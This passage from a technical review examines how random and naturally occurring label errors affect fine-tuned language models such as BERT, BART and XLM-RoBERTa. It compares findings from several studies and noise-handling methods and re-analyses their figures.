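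The match is rough, because most of the ModernBERT figures come from single runs and the smaller sets received fewer training updates. When Khan and Misri gave 564 examples as many updates as the full set, accuracy rose by 1.9 points. But if the pattern holds, any objective that produces good features should help under random label noise, because the model can learn the task from the remaining correct labels without any special denoising ability.

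### A contrary result

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) found the opposite in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*. They compared ten classifiers on SST-2 and IMDB, two sets of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Three were transformers (BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large), and one was a bag-of-words model. The other six used word vectors from Word2Vec or GloVe, two older methods of representing words as lists of numbers. They combined the vectors by summing them, with a convolutional network (CNN), which processes short runs of words, or with an LSTM, which processes one word at a time.

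They flipped 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training labels and left the evaluation data unchanged. Their robustness score is the change in noise rate divided by the change in accuracy, averaged over the steps from one noise rate to the next. A high score means that accuracy changes little as more labels are flipped. By this measure, the transformers as a group did worse than the LSTMs and the simplest models, and better only than the CNNs.

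The robustness score penalizes accurate models. With half the labels flipped, every model has to fall to about 50%, and a model that starts at 94% has further to fall than one that starts at 81%. Because the score divides by the change in accuracy, a single small change can also dominate the average. The summed Word2Vec vectors had 80.8% accuracy with clean labels and 80.5% with 30% flips, which contributes a ratio of about 130, whereas BERT-base's fall from 91.4% to 80.4% contributes 2.7. The Word2Vec model has the best robustness score of the ten and the lowest clean accuracy.

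The transformers' results also seem to include failed training runs. The paper gives two accuracies for RoBERTa-large with 30% of labels flipped, 88.65% in one table and 69.75% in another. The lower figure is almost exactly the average of 88.65% and 50.86%, the model's score with half the labels flipped. The higher figure is probably its result on one set of reviews, and on the other set it probably learned to give every review the same answer. BERT-base's figures at 70% flips fit the same pattern.

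The paper's figures for overfitting support this reading. On IMDB with 30% flips, RoBERTa-large's accuracy was 23 points lower on its noisy training labels than on the correct evaluation labels, as expected of a model that ignores most of the errors. On SST-2, the two accuracies were almost equal, as they would be if the model predicted the same label every time. Fine-tuning a large transformer sometimes collapses in this way, for instance when the learning rate is too high, and Mishra and colleagues say they tuned the settings only lightly.

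These are the paper's highest accuracies for some of the models, apparently taken from the better of the two datasets:

| Model | Clean labels | 30% flipped | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 94.9% | 88.7% | 6.2 |
| BERT-large | 93.7% | 88.0% | 5.7 |
| BERT-base | 91.4% | 80.4% | 11.0 |
| LSTM on Word2Vec | 86.3% | 82.9% | 3.3 |
| CNN on GloVe | 90.8% | 72.9% | 17.9 |
| Bag of words | 85.6% | 64.7% | 20.9 |

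The two large transformers remain the most accurate models under noise, and the bag of words falls furthest, in line with what Khan and Misri found for word counts. Part of the contrary result still holds, because the LSTM lost less accuracy than any of the transformers. But the LSTM also had a simpler kind of pre-training, since Word2Vec and GloVe learn their vectors from large amounts of unlabelled text. The study is better evidence against ranking models by accuracy alone than against pre-training.

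### Adding more masked pre-training

Removing pre-training changes a great deal at once. A gentler experiment is to keep BERT as it is and give it some more of the same. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Adaptive Pre-Training for Boosting Learning with Noisy Labels*, did this in three steps:

1. Take the published BERT model.
2. Continue its original pre-training on the unlabelled text of the classification task.
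3. Fine-tune it on the noisy labels as usual.

They tested this on the news stories and film reviews from the random-flip experiments, and on headlines in two West African languages, Yorùbá and Hausa. Keyword rules had labelled the headlines. The table gives average accuracies over five runs (ten for the African languages).

| Data and noise | Peak, plain BERT | Peak, extra pre-training | Final, plain BERT | Final, extra pre-training |
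|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, clean | 94.4 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 94.7 |
| AG-News, 40% symmetric | 92.4 | 92.9 | 84.5 | 82.6 |
| AG-News, 60% symmetric | 89.5 | 91.0 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
| AG-News, 70% symmetric | 85.5 | 87.6 | 43.8 | 36.6 |
| IMDB, clean | 94.0 | 94.9 | 94.0 | 94.8 |
| IMDB, 20% | 92.1 | 93.5 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| IMDB, 40% | 85.9 | 90.8 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
| IMDB, 45% | 80.1 | 84.7 | 59.0 | 58.4 |
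| Yorùbá, keyword rules | 64.7 | 69.6 | 63.9 | 66.8 |
| Hausa, keyword rules | 46.4 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 47.3 |

Peak accuracy improves in every row except Hausa, where it barely moves, although a summary table in the same paper lists a gain of 0.85 points. The gains tend to grow with the noise. On AG-News, extra pre-training adds about half a point with clean labels and 2.1 points with 70% noise, which cuts the drop in accuracy from noise from 8.9 points to 7.2. On IMDB with 40% noise, it cuts the drop from 8.1 points to about 4. Most of these differences are well outside the variation between runs, although the difference on IMDB with 45% noise is borderline.

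Here the benefit from denoising pre-training increases with label noise, as was expected for BART but not found. But besides changing the amount of denoising practice, the experiment made BERT familiar with the vocabulary and style of the texts it would have to classify. Left-to-right training on the same texts might have helped as much, but Zhu and colleagues did not try it. The large gain on Yorùbá fits the familiarity explanation, since a model that has seen little text in a language can learn the most from more of it, but the result for Hausa does not.

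Final accuracy fits less well with the idea that extra pre-training makes a model generally resistant to wrong labels. When training ran to the end, extra masked pre-training lowered accuracy on AG-News by 1.9 points at 40% noise and by about 7 points at 60% and 70%. The model reached a higher peak accuracy but then lost more, so early stopping became more important. One plausible reason for the larger loss is that the model had already seen the training texts many times before fine-tuning and could tell them apart more easily, which would help it memorise a wrong label for each one.

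*An Investigation of Noise in Morphological Inflection* (Wiemerslage, Yang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of the pre-training objective, because it adds masked pre-training without adding any text. The networks were trained to inflect words, for example to produce "laughed" when given "laugh" and an instruction to use the past tense. The data covered German, Icelandic, Russian and Swedish, and the errors came from an automatic system that had collected the word pairs. A typical error would pair "warp" with "wraps" or mark "cried" as present tense.

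Before this training, they hid 20% of the characters in words from the same training set and had each network restore the words. They then compared networks with and without this step, starting with correct data and adding the faulty pairs in ten equal portions.

Denoising pre-training made the transformer more accurate in all four languages, both on correct data and, by a larger margin, on data containing errors. This is the best direct evidence that denoising practice itself can help against faulty training data. The effect did not carry over to other architectures. Pre-training hardly changed the LSTM's average accuracy, and it harmed one network built to copy most of its input.

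The design also limits how far the result applies to text classification, since producing a word letter by letter is quite different from choosing one of several categories. Wiemerslage and colleagues added faulty pairs without removing correct ones, so noisier sets were larger, and accuracy sometimes rose with the noise. They compared masking only with no pre-training, so another objective might have done as well.

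### What a clean test would need

A fair test needs two models that differ only in their objective. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Seq vs Seq* with Ettin, a suite of paired encoders and decoders ranging from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same number of layers and the same width, and they trained on the same text, up to two trillion tokens. The encoder learned to predict masked tokens, while the decoder learned to predict the next token from left to right.

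With correct labels, the encoders are clearly better at classification. On MNLI, which Lewis and colleagues also used, the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2% and the much larger 400-million-parameter decoder 88.2%. Because of this head start, a test of the denoising explanation should compare drops:

extra protection = drop of the decoder − drop of the encoder.

If masked pre-training protects against wrong labels, this difference should be positive and grow with the noise rate. Each model would need its own tuned learning rate and several runs at every noise rate. Assuming the same run-to-run spread as in the seven-model comparison, five runs instead of one would reduce the standard error of the difference from 1.2–1.5 points to roughly 0.8–1.2. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the size of the test set, so repeating the experiment on several datasets would help more than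 adding more runs.

An Ettin pair would not fully isolate the effect of the objective, because its two models also differ in reading direction. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* by training 38 models on identical text, some by masking and some left to right, and then letting all of them read in both directions during fine-tuning. Masking generally gave better results on classification. The models trained left to right were less sensitive to learning rate, which could matter when noisy labels make training less stable.

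Their suite would also allow a stricter test. Some models learned with 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the words masked, and others began with left-to-right training and switched to masking after a quarter, half or three quarters of the steps. If denoising practice protects a model from wrong labels, the accuracy drop should change in some regular way with the amount of masking. If it doesn't, that would suggest that the objective matters little, at least for models of this kind.

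Neither group fine-tuned its models on noisy labels, and as of December 2026 no one appears to have published such a test on either suite. The suites could show whether masking helps in general, but neither includes an encoder-decoder trained, like BART, to reconstruct corrupted text. Testing what Wu and colleagues say about BART would require training a matching model.

The closest comparison of encoders and decoders tests noisy text rather than noisy labels. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), a study of event detection in Bangla, found that encoders scored higher than large decoder models on clean text, but their scores fell more when the text contained spelling or speech-recognition errors. Adding damaged text to the training data narrowed the gap considerably. Model size may explain part of the difference. But denoising pre-training should help most with damaged text, and even there it was not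 enough to make the encoders more robust than the decoders.

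## Random flips against confusable errors at the same rate

Two training sets with the same share of wrong labels can harm a model to very different degrees. Random flips usually do less harm than errors that give similar texts the same wrong label, because randomly flipped labels scatter and rarely outnumber the correct one among similar texts. Some methods designed for noisy labels also fail on the more harmful kind. On NoisywikiHow, BART's peak accuracy at 60% noise was only 1.7 points lower with imitated human errors than with random flips. On the product titles of *AlleNoise*, at 40% noise, accuracy fell 12 points further when each category's errors all went to one other category than when they were spread evenly.

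### BART under two kinds of noise

Wu and colleagues trained BART on the same 73,343 how-to steps with either symmetric flips or imitated errors. A flip changes the label, whereas an imitated error keeps it and swaps in a similar step from outside the 158 categories. These are the peak accuracies:

| Noise rate | Imitated errors | Random flips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60.28% | 59.83% | +0.45 |
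| 20% | 58.94% | 58.89% | +0.05 |
| 40% | 54.57% | 55.66% | −1.09 |
| 60% | 49.75% | 51.49% | −1.74 |

Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model generalises "much better" under realistic noise. They base this on a separate experiment in which they trained BART for 20 epochs and plotted its test accuracy by epoch. At 40% and 60% noise, the curve stayed much flatter with imitated errors than with random flips.

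Both results can hold because a model that loses little accuracy after its peak can still have a lower peak. Suppose that accuracy falls from 51.5% to 44% under random flips and from 49.8% to 48% under imitated errors (the end points are invented). The model trained on random flips would then be more accurate with early stopping but less accurate without it.

How the two kinds of error enter the data plausibly explains both results. A memorised random flip ties a wrong goal to the sort of step that appears in the test set, so long training does damage. A memorised imitated error concerns a step from a category that the test set doesn't contain, so it does less damage. The lower peak with imitated errors may come from the correct examples that remain. At 60% noise, random flips leave a representative 40% of the examples correct. The imitation replaces the most confusable steps first, so the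 only correct examples BART trains on are the 40% with the weakest lookalikes, but the test includes confusable steps.

The 1.74-point gap is borderline by itself, with a standard error of about 0.8 to 1.1 points if scores vary between runs by the half point assumed earlier. But Wu and colleagues also trained BART with six noise-handling methods, and at 40% and 60% noise all six scored higher with random flips than with imitated errors, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. These runs share their training data and test steps, so they are weaker evidence than twelve independent comparisons. The differences at 10% and 20% are too small to mean anything. At the two higher rates, BART's five best guesses included the right answer slightly more often with imitated errors (by 0.35 and 0.55 points), so these errors hurt its choice between close candidates.

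### Why low loss stops marking a correct label

Random flips are easy to find because they surprise the model. At the fourth epoch, with 40% noise, Wu and colleagues plotted the losses of correct and wrong examples. With random flips the two groups were well apart, and with imitated errors they overlapped closely. Invented probabilities show how this comes about:

| Training step | Recorded label | Is the label right? | Probability the model gives it | Loss |
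|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take prescription weight loss medications | Losing Weight | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Talk about food differently | Losing Weight | Yes | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Place the bananas on a wire rack | Steaming Food | No (imitated error) | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Take prescription weight loss medications | Growing Fruit | No (random flip) | 0.002 | 6.2 |

Any loss threshold between 2.3 and 6.2 removes the random flip and keeps both correct examples, but any threshold that removes the banana step also removes the vague but correct step about food. NoisywikiHow has many such vague steps, so a high loss there often means only that a step is hard to classify.

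*Fine-tuning Pretrained Language Models with Noisy Labels* (2023) describes a similar problem, in which pre-trained models memorise wrong labels early and are about as confident on mislabelled examples as on correctly labelled ones. In *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023), a cleaning procedure removed both correctly labelled and mislabelled headlines, and lowered the noise rate of the rule-labelled Yorùbá data only from 33% to 31%.

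Co-teaching discards correctly labeled examples when their losses overlap with those of mislabeled ones. It trains two networks, and each passes the other the low-loss part of every batch. Wu and colleagues set the discarded share equal to the true noise rate, which a practitioner would seldom know. At 60% noise, about 29,300 of the training examples are correctly labeled. If loss separated the two groups perfectly, the networks would train on exactly those examples. If loss were unrelated to whether a label was correct, they would keep 11,700 correct examples and 17,600 wrong ones, so the noise rate would stay the same and 60% of the correct examples would be lost. In the 54 smallest categories, the average number of correct examples would fall from 98 to 39.

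Co-teaching's best settings fit this account. It did best on random flips when it phased in the discarding over three epochs. On imitated errors the best setting was eight epochs, so the discarding reached full strength only near the end of training.

### Gains from noise-handling methods

This table shows how many points each method added to plain BART's peak accuracy:

| Method | What it does | Clean labels | 20% imitated | 20% random | 60% imitated | 60% random |
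|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Retrains on the model's own averaged predictions | +1.57 | +2.55 | +2.52 | +2.98 | +3.17 |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of two examples and their labels | +0.36 | −0.02 | +0.89 | +1.84 | +0.31 |
| Data Parameter | Learns from the easier examples first | +0.19 | +0.03 | +0.67 | +1.19 | +0.20 |
| CNLCU | Picks low-loss examples, allowing for uncertainty in the loss | −0.47 | −0.61 | +0.60 | +1.16 | +1.02 |
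| SR | Pushes the model to favour a single category | +0.60 | −0.16 | +0.62 | +0.39 | +0.41 |
| Co-teaching | Two networks exchange low-loss examples | −0.04 | −0.46 | +1.08 | −0.55 | +1.46 |

SEAL is the only method that clearly helped under both kinds of noise. It averages the model's probabilities for each training example over the course of training, then trains again with those averages in place of the recorded labels. For example, the step about rinsing off a paste might get 60% "Making Skin Look Lighter" and 30% "Coloring Hair" instead of only "Coloring Hair". The averages include early epochs, when the model has learned general patterns but has memorised little. Wu and colleagues ran four rounds of this, which takes a lot of compute.

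SEAL adds 1.57 points even on clean labels, which accounts for about half of its gain at 60% noise. The rest, about 1.4 points on imitated errors and 1.6 on random flips, comes from protecting against wrong labels.

Even so, adding SEAL affects accuracy more than most changes of model do. At 60% imitated noise, it raises BART from 49.75% to 52.73%, 1.9 points above RoBERTa, the best of the seven plain models at that rate. This 2.98-point gain is larger than BART's lead over BERT (1.55 points), GPT-2 (1.50) or T5 (2.28), and only ALBERT trails BART by more. Wu and colleagues tried these methods only on BART, so it is unknown whether SEAL would help RoBERTa as much.

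The other gains are about as small as the gaps between neighbouring models, and a few could easily be luck. Wu and colleagues tuned the settings for each method but used the common settings for plain BART, so the comparison slightly favours the methods.

Wu and colleagues conclude that many methods can handle artificial noise but not realistic noise. The results at 20% noise support this. The five methods other than SEAL gained 0.8 points on average with random flips and lost 0.2 with imitated errors. At 60% the contrast disappears, with average gains of 0.7 points on random flips and 0.8 on imitated errors. CNLCU and Data Parameter, which rely on low loss, each gained more than a point on imitated errors. This may be because the extra errors at 60% use worse-matching texts, which are easier to recognise. Only co-teaching shows the expected failure at both rates.

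### Why errors in rare categories cost most

Wu and colleagues' test with 10% noise in one group of categories at a time also allows a rough estimate of the damage inside each group. The last column divides the drop in BART's accuracy by the group's share of the test set:

| Where the errors are | Wrong labels in that group | BART's accuracy | Drop from clean | Group's share of test steps | Implied drop inside the group |
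|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar sub-categories | 18% | 60.14% | 1.6 | 43% | 3.7 |
| Specialist topics | 36% | 59.65% | 2.1 | 23% | 9.1 |
| Rare categories | 55% | 57.99% | 3.7 | 34% | 10.9 |

The estimate assumes that the errors harm only their own group and that 10% refers to the whole training set. The second assumption is almost certainly right. If the rate were 10% of the group, the standard dataset would contain the same errors in rare categories plus others elsewhere, yet BART scored 2.3 points higher on it.

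The implied drops rise with the local noise rate. With errors in all categories, BART lost about 11 points at a 55% noise rate (interpolated from its results at 40% and 60%), almost exactly the drop in the rare categories. So there is little sign that rare categories are more fragile at a given noise rate. They lose more accuracy because the same 7,300 errors make up a larger share of their examples, leaving each rare category with an average of about 110 correctly labeled examples and 136 mislabeled ones.

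The same noise rate does more harm when the whole dataset is small. Khan and Misri found that 20% random flips lowered their encoder's score by 3.4 points with 2,818 training labels and by 5.6 points with half as many, though each figure comes from comparing single runs.

Every noise-handling method in the comparison did worse against errors in rare categories than against the other two kinds of error. Wu and colleagues also tried five methods for data with many small categories. The papers that introduced those methods report gains of 7 to 21 points on images, but none of the methods added more than about 2.5 points on NoisywikiHow.

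### One rival or many

Unlike random flips, confusable errors assign a plausible wrong label, and errors within a category tend to share the same one. Khan and Misri tested the combined effect by changing 20% of the labels to the wrong option their clean models most often confused with the correct one. All the mislabelled questions about logins, for example, were labelled as questions about passwords. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 for random flips at the same rate. They estimate that the 2,818 labels were then as useful as about 455 correct ones, compared with about 1,100 under random flips.

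Khan and Misri used the test questions to choose the tempting wrong answers, which may exaggerate the gap. They also didn't test a fixed but arbitrary wrong answer, so their results can't show which of the two differences matters.

AlleNoise includes that missing test. It fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on product titles in 5,692 categories and flipped labels in four ways. It reports final accuracy averaged over five data splits, which was 74.9% with clean labels.

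| Where the flipped labels go | Accuracy at 15% noise | Accuracy at 40% noise | Drop at 15% | Drop at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly to all other categories | 72.0% | 67.3% | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| To the next category in the list | 71.9% | 55.2% | 2.9 | 19.7 |
| To a neighbour in the catalogue, such as winter for summer tires | 71.8% | 52.9% | 3.1 | 22.0 |
| To categories that the model tends to confuse | 70.8% | 54.0% | 4.1 | 20.8 |

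At 40% noise, sending all flips to one arbitrary wrong label lowers accuracy by 12 points more than spreading them evenly, and choosing a similar product as the wrong label lowers it by only about two more. Most of the harm at that rate therefore comes from concentrating the flips. At 15%, concentration does almost no harm, because the correct label still leads the wrong one by 85 to 15. Khan and Misri saw a large gap at 20%, perhaps because they had about a hundredth as many training examples, which makes the correct label's lead less reliable.

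Similarity between categories has another effect that accuracy partly hides. The researchers measured how often the model gave a mislabelled validation title the same wrong label, although it had never trained on that title. For the first two kinds of flip, the share was close to zero, so whatever the model memorised didn't carry over to new titles. For flips between similar categories, it was 2% to 8%. For sellers' real mistakes, it was as high as 70%, and accuracy fell by 11 points at only 15% noise.

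In *NoisyAG-News*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024) compared five models on news stories, using early stopping. At 38% noise, BART scored 92.0% with both symmetric and single-flip noise, 90.0% with flips that copied how often human annotators had confused each pair of categories, and 78.5% with the annotators' actual errors. Copying this transition matrix reproduced only a small part of the harm, because the matrix leaves out which stories people mislabel.

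The copied flips also changed the ranking of models. XLNet lost the least accuracy on NoisywikiHow, but here it lost the most, at 7.0 points against 3.7 for BART and RoBERTa. That result is uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists XLNet's accuracy as 90.3% instead of 86.8% on what appears to be the same test.

Selecting training examples by their loss is risky when label errors are concentrated. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, co-teaching left BERT's accuracy unchanged at 91.6% under 38% symmetric flips, but reduced it from 87.9% to 75.2% under the copied flips. On the product titles, a method that drops the highest-loss 40% of every batch scored 10 to 13 points below plain training under the three concentrated kinds of flip. Co-teaching scored 4 to 6 points above plain training there, but it started discarding examples only at the eighth of ten epochs.

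Early-learning regularisation, which Liu, Razavian and colleagues proposed alongside their proof that models learn before they memorise, did better. It keeps all the training data and pulls the model towards a running average of its own earlier predictions. At 40% noise it recovered 8 to 11 points when the flips were concentrated and none when they were spread evenly. No method in the study noticeably improved on plain training when the labels contained the sellers' real mistakes.

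### Errors in tight clusters

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, studied errors that cover a whole patch of similar examples. They worked with images, and their starting point was a measure of memorisation:

memorisation = P(recorded label | trained with the example) − P(recorded label | trained without it).

A low score can mean that the model never learns the label, in which case both probabilities are low. It can also mean that other examples teach the label, in which case both are high and the model would give that label even without this example.

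To estimate the two probabilities, Lim and colleagues trained 1,500 networks on CIFAR-10 photos with human labels, each time leaving out a different random part of the examples under study. They did the same with random flips that had the same transition matrix. Wrong human labels fell more often than random flips into the group where both probabilities were above 0.6, so the networks had learned them as if they were correct. Many of these photos clustered together, including a group of deer labelled as horses, some of which may be moose.

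Their cluster-based noise imitates this pattern. It picks random points within each category on a map of image similarity, and relabels every photo within a set distance of them as the nearest other category. They compared it with errors placed near the boundaries between categories, so their results don't show how clustered errors compare with random flips. For ordinary training, the test accuracies were:

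| Photos and noise rate | Errors near boundaries | Errors in clusters |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 35% | 84.4% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 70% | 46.6% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 35% | 63.4% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 70% | 47.1% | 17.5% |

Every label inside a cluster is wrong, so there is no correct majority to learn from. A classifier that learned the clustered labels perfectly would be right on 65% of new photos at 35% noise and on 30% at 70% noise. At 35% noise, the CIFAR-10 network scored 10 points above that figure, which means it didn't fully learn the clusters. At 70% noise, it scored slightly below 30%.

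Lim and colleagues also propose a remedy that mixes each photo's label with the labels of its 100 nearest neighbours. Combined with an existing method, it reached 92.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 35% clustered errors. Much of that gain probably comes from the features used to find the neighbours, which come from a model pre-trained on 400 million image-text pairs. With 70% clustered errors, this combination and the four other special methods they tested all scored below ordinary training on both sets of photos.

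## Errors that arose naturally: rules, annotators and language models as labellers

A model fine-tuned on labels with naturally occurring errors often ends up about as accurate as those labels. Random errors do much less harm. When 40% of the labels on AG-News were wrong at random, BERT classified 92% of new stories correctly. When keyword rules mislabelled 50% of a set of Hausa headlines, multilingual BERT got only 47% right.

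Label errors arise naturally when rules, people or, increasingly, language models assign the labels. Most studies of these errors fine-tuned a single pre-trained model, so they provide much better evidence on how accuracy falls than on which model to choose.

### Keyword rules

Zhu and colleagues used news headlines from BBC Yorùbá and Voice of America's Hausa service. Every training headline has one topic label from a person and another from a keyword rule. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT on each set of labels separately and tested both models on human labels. The table gives averages over ten runs.

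| Headlines | Rule labels that are right | Peak accuracy, human labels | Peak accuracy, rule labels | Final accuracy, rule labels | Drop at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa (5 topics, 2,045 for training) | 49.6% | 83.6% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 36.6 |
| Yorùbá (7 topics, 1,340 for training) | 66.7% | 74.5% | 64.7% | 63.9% | 9.7 |

On both Hausa and Yorùbá, BERT was slightly less accurate than the rules, as expected if it had largely learned the rules themselves. Early stopping did not help on Hausa and added less than a point on Yorùbá, which fits the argument that a network learns errors early if they share a pattern.

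Every training headline has both a correct label and one assigned by rules, so Zhu and colleagues could calculate the true transition matrix. For Yorùbá, the most common label for every topic is the correct one. For Hausa, this fails for the topic "Nigeria", where wrong labels far outnumber correct ones, so a model that learns the most common label will tend to misclassify those headlines. The rules also put many politics headlines under "Nigeria", as a search for place names might, and headlines from several topics under "World".

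The small training sets probably add to the damage, since AG-News has about 50 times as many examples as the Hausa set. But size is unlikely to be the main cause, because Khan and Misri trained on only 2,818 messages and their encoder still scored 78% with 40% random flips. Flipping the human Hausa labels at random would have separated the effect of size from the effect of the type of label error, but Zhu and colleagues did not try it.

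None of the four noise-handling methods that Zhu and colleagues tested helped much. Passing BERT's output through the true transition matrix, which does not depend on the text, raised accuracy by 1.2 points on Yorùbá and lowered it by 0.4 on Hausa. Co-teaching cut accuracy on Hausa to 31.7%, even though they gave it the true noise rate.

*Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* reports somewhat better results on the same headlines. The best method was CETA, which puts two deliberately different classifiers on top of one encoder and trains them only on the examples where they agree. It scored 49.3% on Hausa and 68.1% on Yorùbá, gains of 2.3 and 3.4 points over plain BERT. Averaging the predictions of plain BERT, co-teaching and CETA gave smaller gains of 1.3 and 3.1 points.

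These gains are uncertain as well as small. The paper's figures for plain BERT on the rule labels match those of Zhu and colleagues to the second decimal, including the spread between runs, so they probably come from that earlier study. It used a learning rate less than half the newer paper's, and its BERT scored 1.8 points lower on clean Yorùbá labels, so some of the gain may come from the different settings. Co-teaching scored 48.1% on Hausa in the newer paper, 16 points more than in the older one, which suggests that settings can matter. The test sets hold only 582 Hausa and 379 Yorùbá headlines, so each accuracy has a sampling error of 2 to 2.5 points.

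### Annotators who disagree with experts

Rules make the same mistake every time they meet the same keyword. People are less consistent, but their errors also follow patterns. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, built training sets from such errors. They used TweetNLP, a collection of 1,827 tweets in which experts had tagged each of the 26,435 words and symbols by part of speech (noun, verb and so on). Crowd workers had later tagged the same tweets. Chong and colleagues replaced expert labels with crowd labels in three ways:

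- **Dissenting label.** Replace randomly chosen expert labels with crowd labels that disagree with them.
- **Dissenting worker.** Pick one worker at random and adopt all of that worker's disagreements with the experts. Add more workers until the noise reaches the target rate.
- **Crowd majority.** Adopt the label that most workers chose, wherever it differs from the experts' label.

DeBERTa-v3-base was fine-tuned at eight noise rates from 0% to 20%. Accuracy measured against the expert labels stayed high when the noise came from random flips, or from flips that copied how often each tag replaces another. It fell steadily as the noise rate rose when the noise came from human errors, which were more systematic.

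Human labelling errors are harder to detect than random flips because their losses are closer to those of correct labels. Chong and colleagues measured the distance between the losses of wrong and correct labels at 5% noise, meaning roughly how far the losses in one group would have to shift to match those in the other. It was 5.6 for random flips, 4.0 for dissenting labels, 3.4 for dissenting workers and 2.3 for crowd majorities. For errors in the IMDB film reviews that crowd workers had checked and confirmed, the distance was 2.7, compared with 5.0 for random flips on the same reviews. Errors that most annotators share therefore resemble real mistakes most closely and are the hardest to tell from correct labels.

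A test set can hide the damage from label noise if it has the same kind of errors as the training set. In one version of TweetNLP, 5% of the labels were wrong and mostly came from individual workers. In another, the crowd majority supplied all the labels, and 20.5% were wrong. DeBERTa scored 89.3% on the noisy test labels of both versions. Against the expert labels, it scored 92.8% on the first and 82.0% on the second. Scattered test errors lower a good model's score, whereas shared errors raise the score of a model that repeats them. The 82.0% is close to the 79.5% of crowd-majority labels that were right.

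*Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* applied the same idea to BERT. It used TweetNLP and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | Clean labels | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetNLP | 91.0% | 82.1% | 74.5% | 73.0% |
| SNLI | 85.0% | 84.8% | 83.8% | 82.0% |

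On TweetNLP, BERT lost nine points at 10% noise, far more than the 0.9% that Tänzer and colleagues measured on name tagging with 30% random errors. The reassuring SNLI result is hard to interpret. At 30% noise, the study's 363,043 training pairs would include about 109,000 wrong labels. Disagreements between annotators can't have supplied that many, because only about 57,000 of SNLI's 570,152 pairs have labels from five annotators. Either the noise rates apply only to those pairs, which would make the true rates much lower, or many of the wrong labels came from another source.

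### Sellers who choose the wrong category

*AlleNoise* contains the largest set of natural errors in text classification. Its 502,310 product titles come from the Polish shopping site Allegro, which machine-translated them into English. Sellers had put 74,094 of the products, about 15%, into the wrong one of 5,692 categories, for example by listing a mobile phone under phone batteries. Customer complaints revealed some errors, and Allegro's staff found others while cleaning up the catalogue. The other titles belong to popular products, whose categories the staff maintain more closely.

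The sellers' errors lowered XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy almost four times as much as random flips at the same rate. The errors are concentrated in certain categories. In many categories more than half of the labels are wrong, which hardly ever happens when 15% of labels flip at random. Sellers tend to list safety shoes under derby shoes or ankle boots, so the model sees few correct examples of safety shoes. They also list all kinds of car tyres under summer tyres, so that category contains many products that don't belong there.

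If the model repeated the sellers' errors as often on the test set as on the validation titles (up to 70% of the time), these errors would account for about 10 points of its error rate, nearly as much as the 11-point drop in accuracy. The match is only approximate, because the model would have misclassified some of those titles anyway. Still, it seems to have learned how sellers misfile products.

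In Huang and colleagues' experiments on AG-News, BART reproduced only some of the annotators' errors. It reached 78.5% accuracy although only 62% of its training labels were correct, so it had recovered part of the pattern behind the correct labels.

### Six labellers for the same sentences

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared several kinds of natural error on the same text. They took 5,885 training sentences from the CoNLL03 news collection, which contain 9,685 names, and collected six faulty sets of labels for them. They defined each set's noise rate as 100 minus its F1 against a corrected version of the labels, then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa large on each set for ten epochs. With the corrected labels, the model reached an F1 of 94.0.

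| Source of the labels | F1 of the labels | F1 of the model | F1 with flips that copy the source's confusions | F1 with uniform random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert annotators | 94.5 | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd, using the correct label if any worker gave it | 84.7 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Lookup in knowledge bases | 68.7 | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Crowd, majority vote | 63.4 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
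| Majority vote of 16 rules and other models | 59.6 | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
| The language model GPT-3.5 | 54.4 | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

The model's F1 is within about eight points of its labels' F1 in every row, whereas with uniform flips at similar rates the model's F1 never falls below 88. Flips that copy the source's confusions reproduce most of the harm here, but only a small part of it on AG-News. One reason may be that many errors in name tagging are missed names, which a transition matrix can represent as names turning into ordinary words.

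Even the experts' errors, only 5.5% of the labels, lowered the score by 4.2 points, while uniform flips at that rate lowered it by 0.2. About three quarters of the experts' errors gave a name the wrong type, and the model learned to make the same kind of error. After training on most of the noisy sets, it labelled organisations as places, which it didn't do after training on the corrected labels. The model also tended to reproduce the other labellers' types of error. Knowledge-base lookup mostly fails by missing names, and missed names made up 65% of the model's errors after training on those labels.

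Merdjanovska and colleagues also worked out how much various remedies could achieve at best. These are the average gains over the six noisy sets:

| Remedy | Average gain in F1 |
|---|---|
| Stopping at the best epoch, chosen with the correct test labels | 0.7 |
| The best of six noise-handling methods | 1.7 |
| Training further on 100 correctly labelled sentences | 6.4 |
| Training only on sentences whose labels are all correct | 10.3 |

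Perfect early stopping barely helps here, although it protected BERT against random label flips on AG-News. The last remedy, removing the mislabelled sentences, is impractical because it requires the true labels, but it shows how much harm the wrong labels do. In the GPT-3.5 set, it leaves only 1,705 of 4,879 sentences, yet F1 rises from 62.6 to 75.7. Checking 100 sentences by hand takes little work and improved F1 more than any of the automatic methods.

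### Labels written by language models

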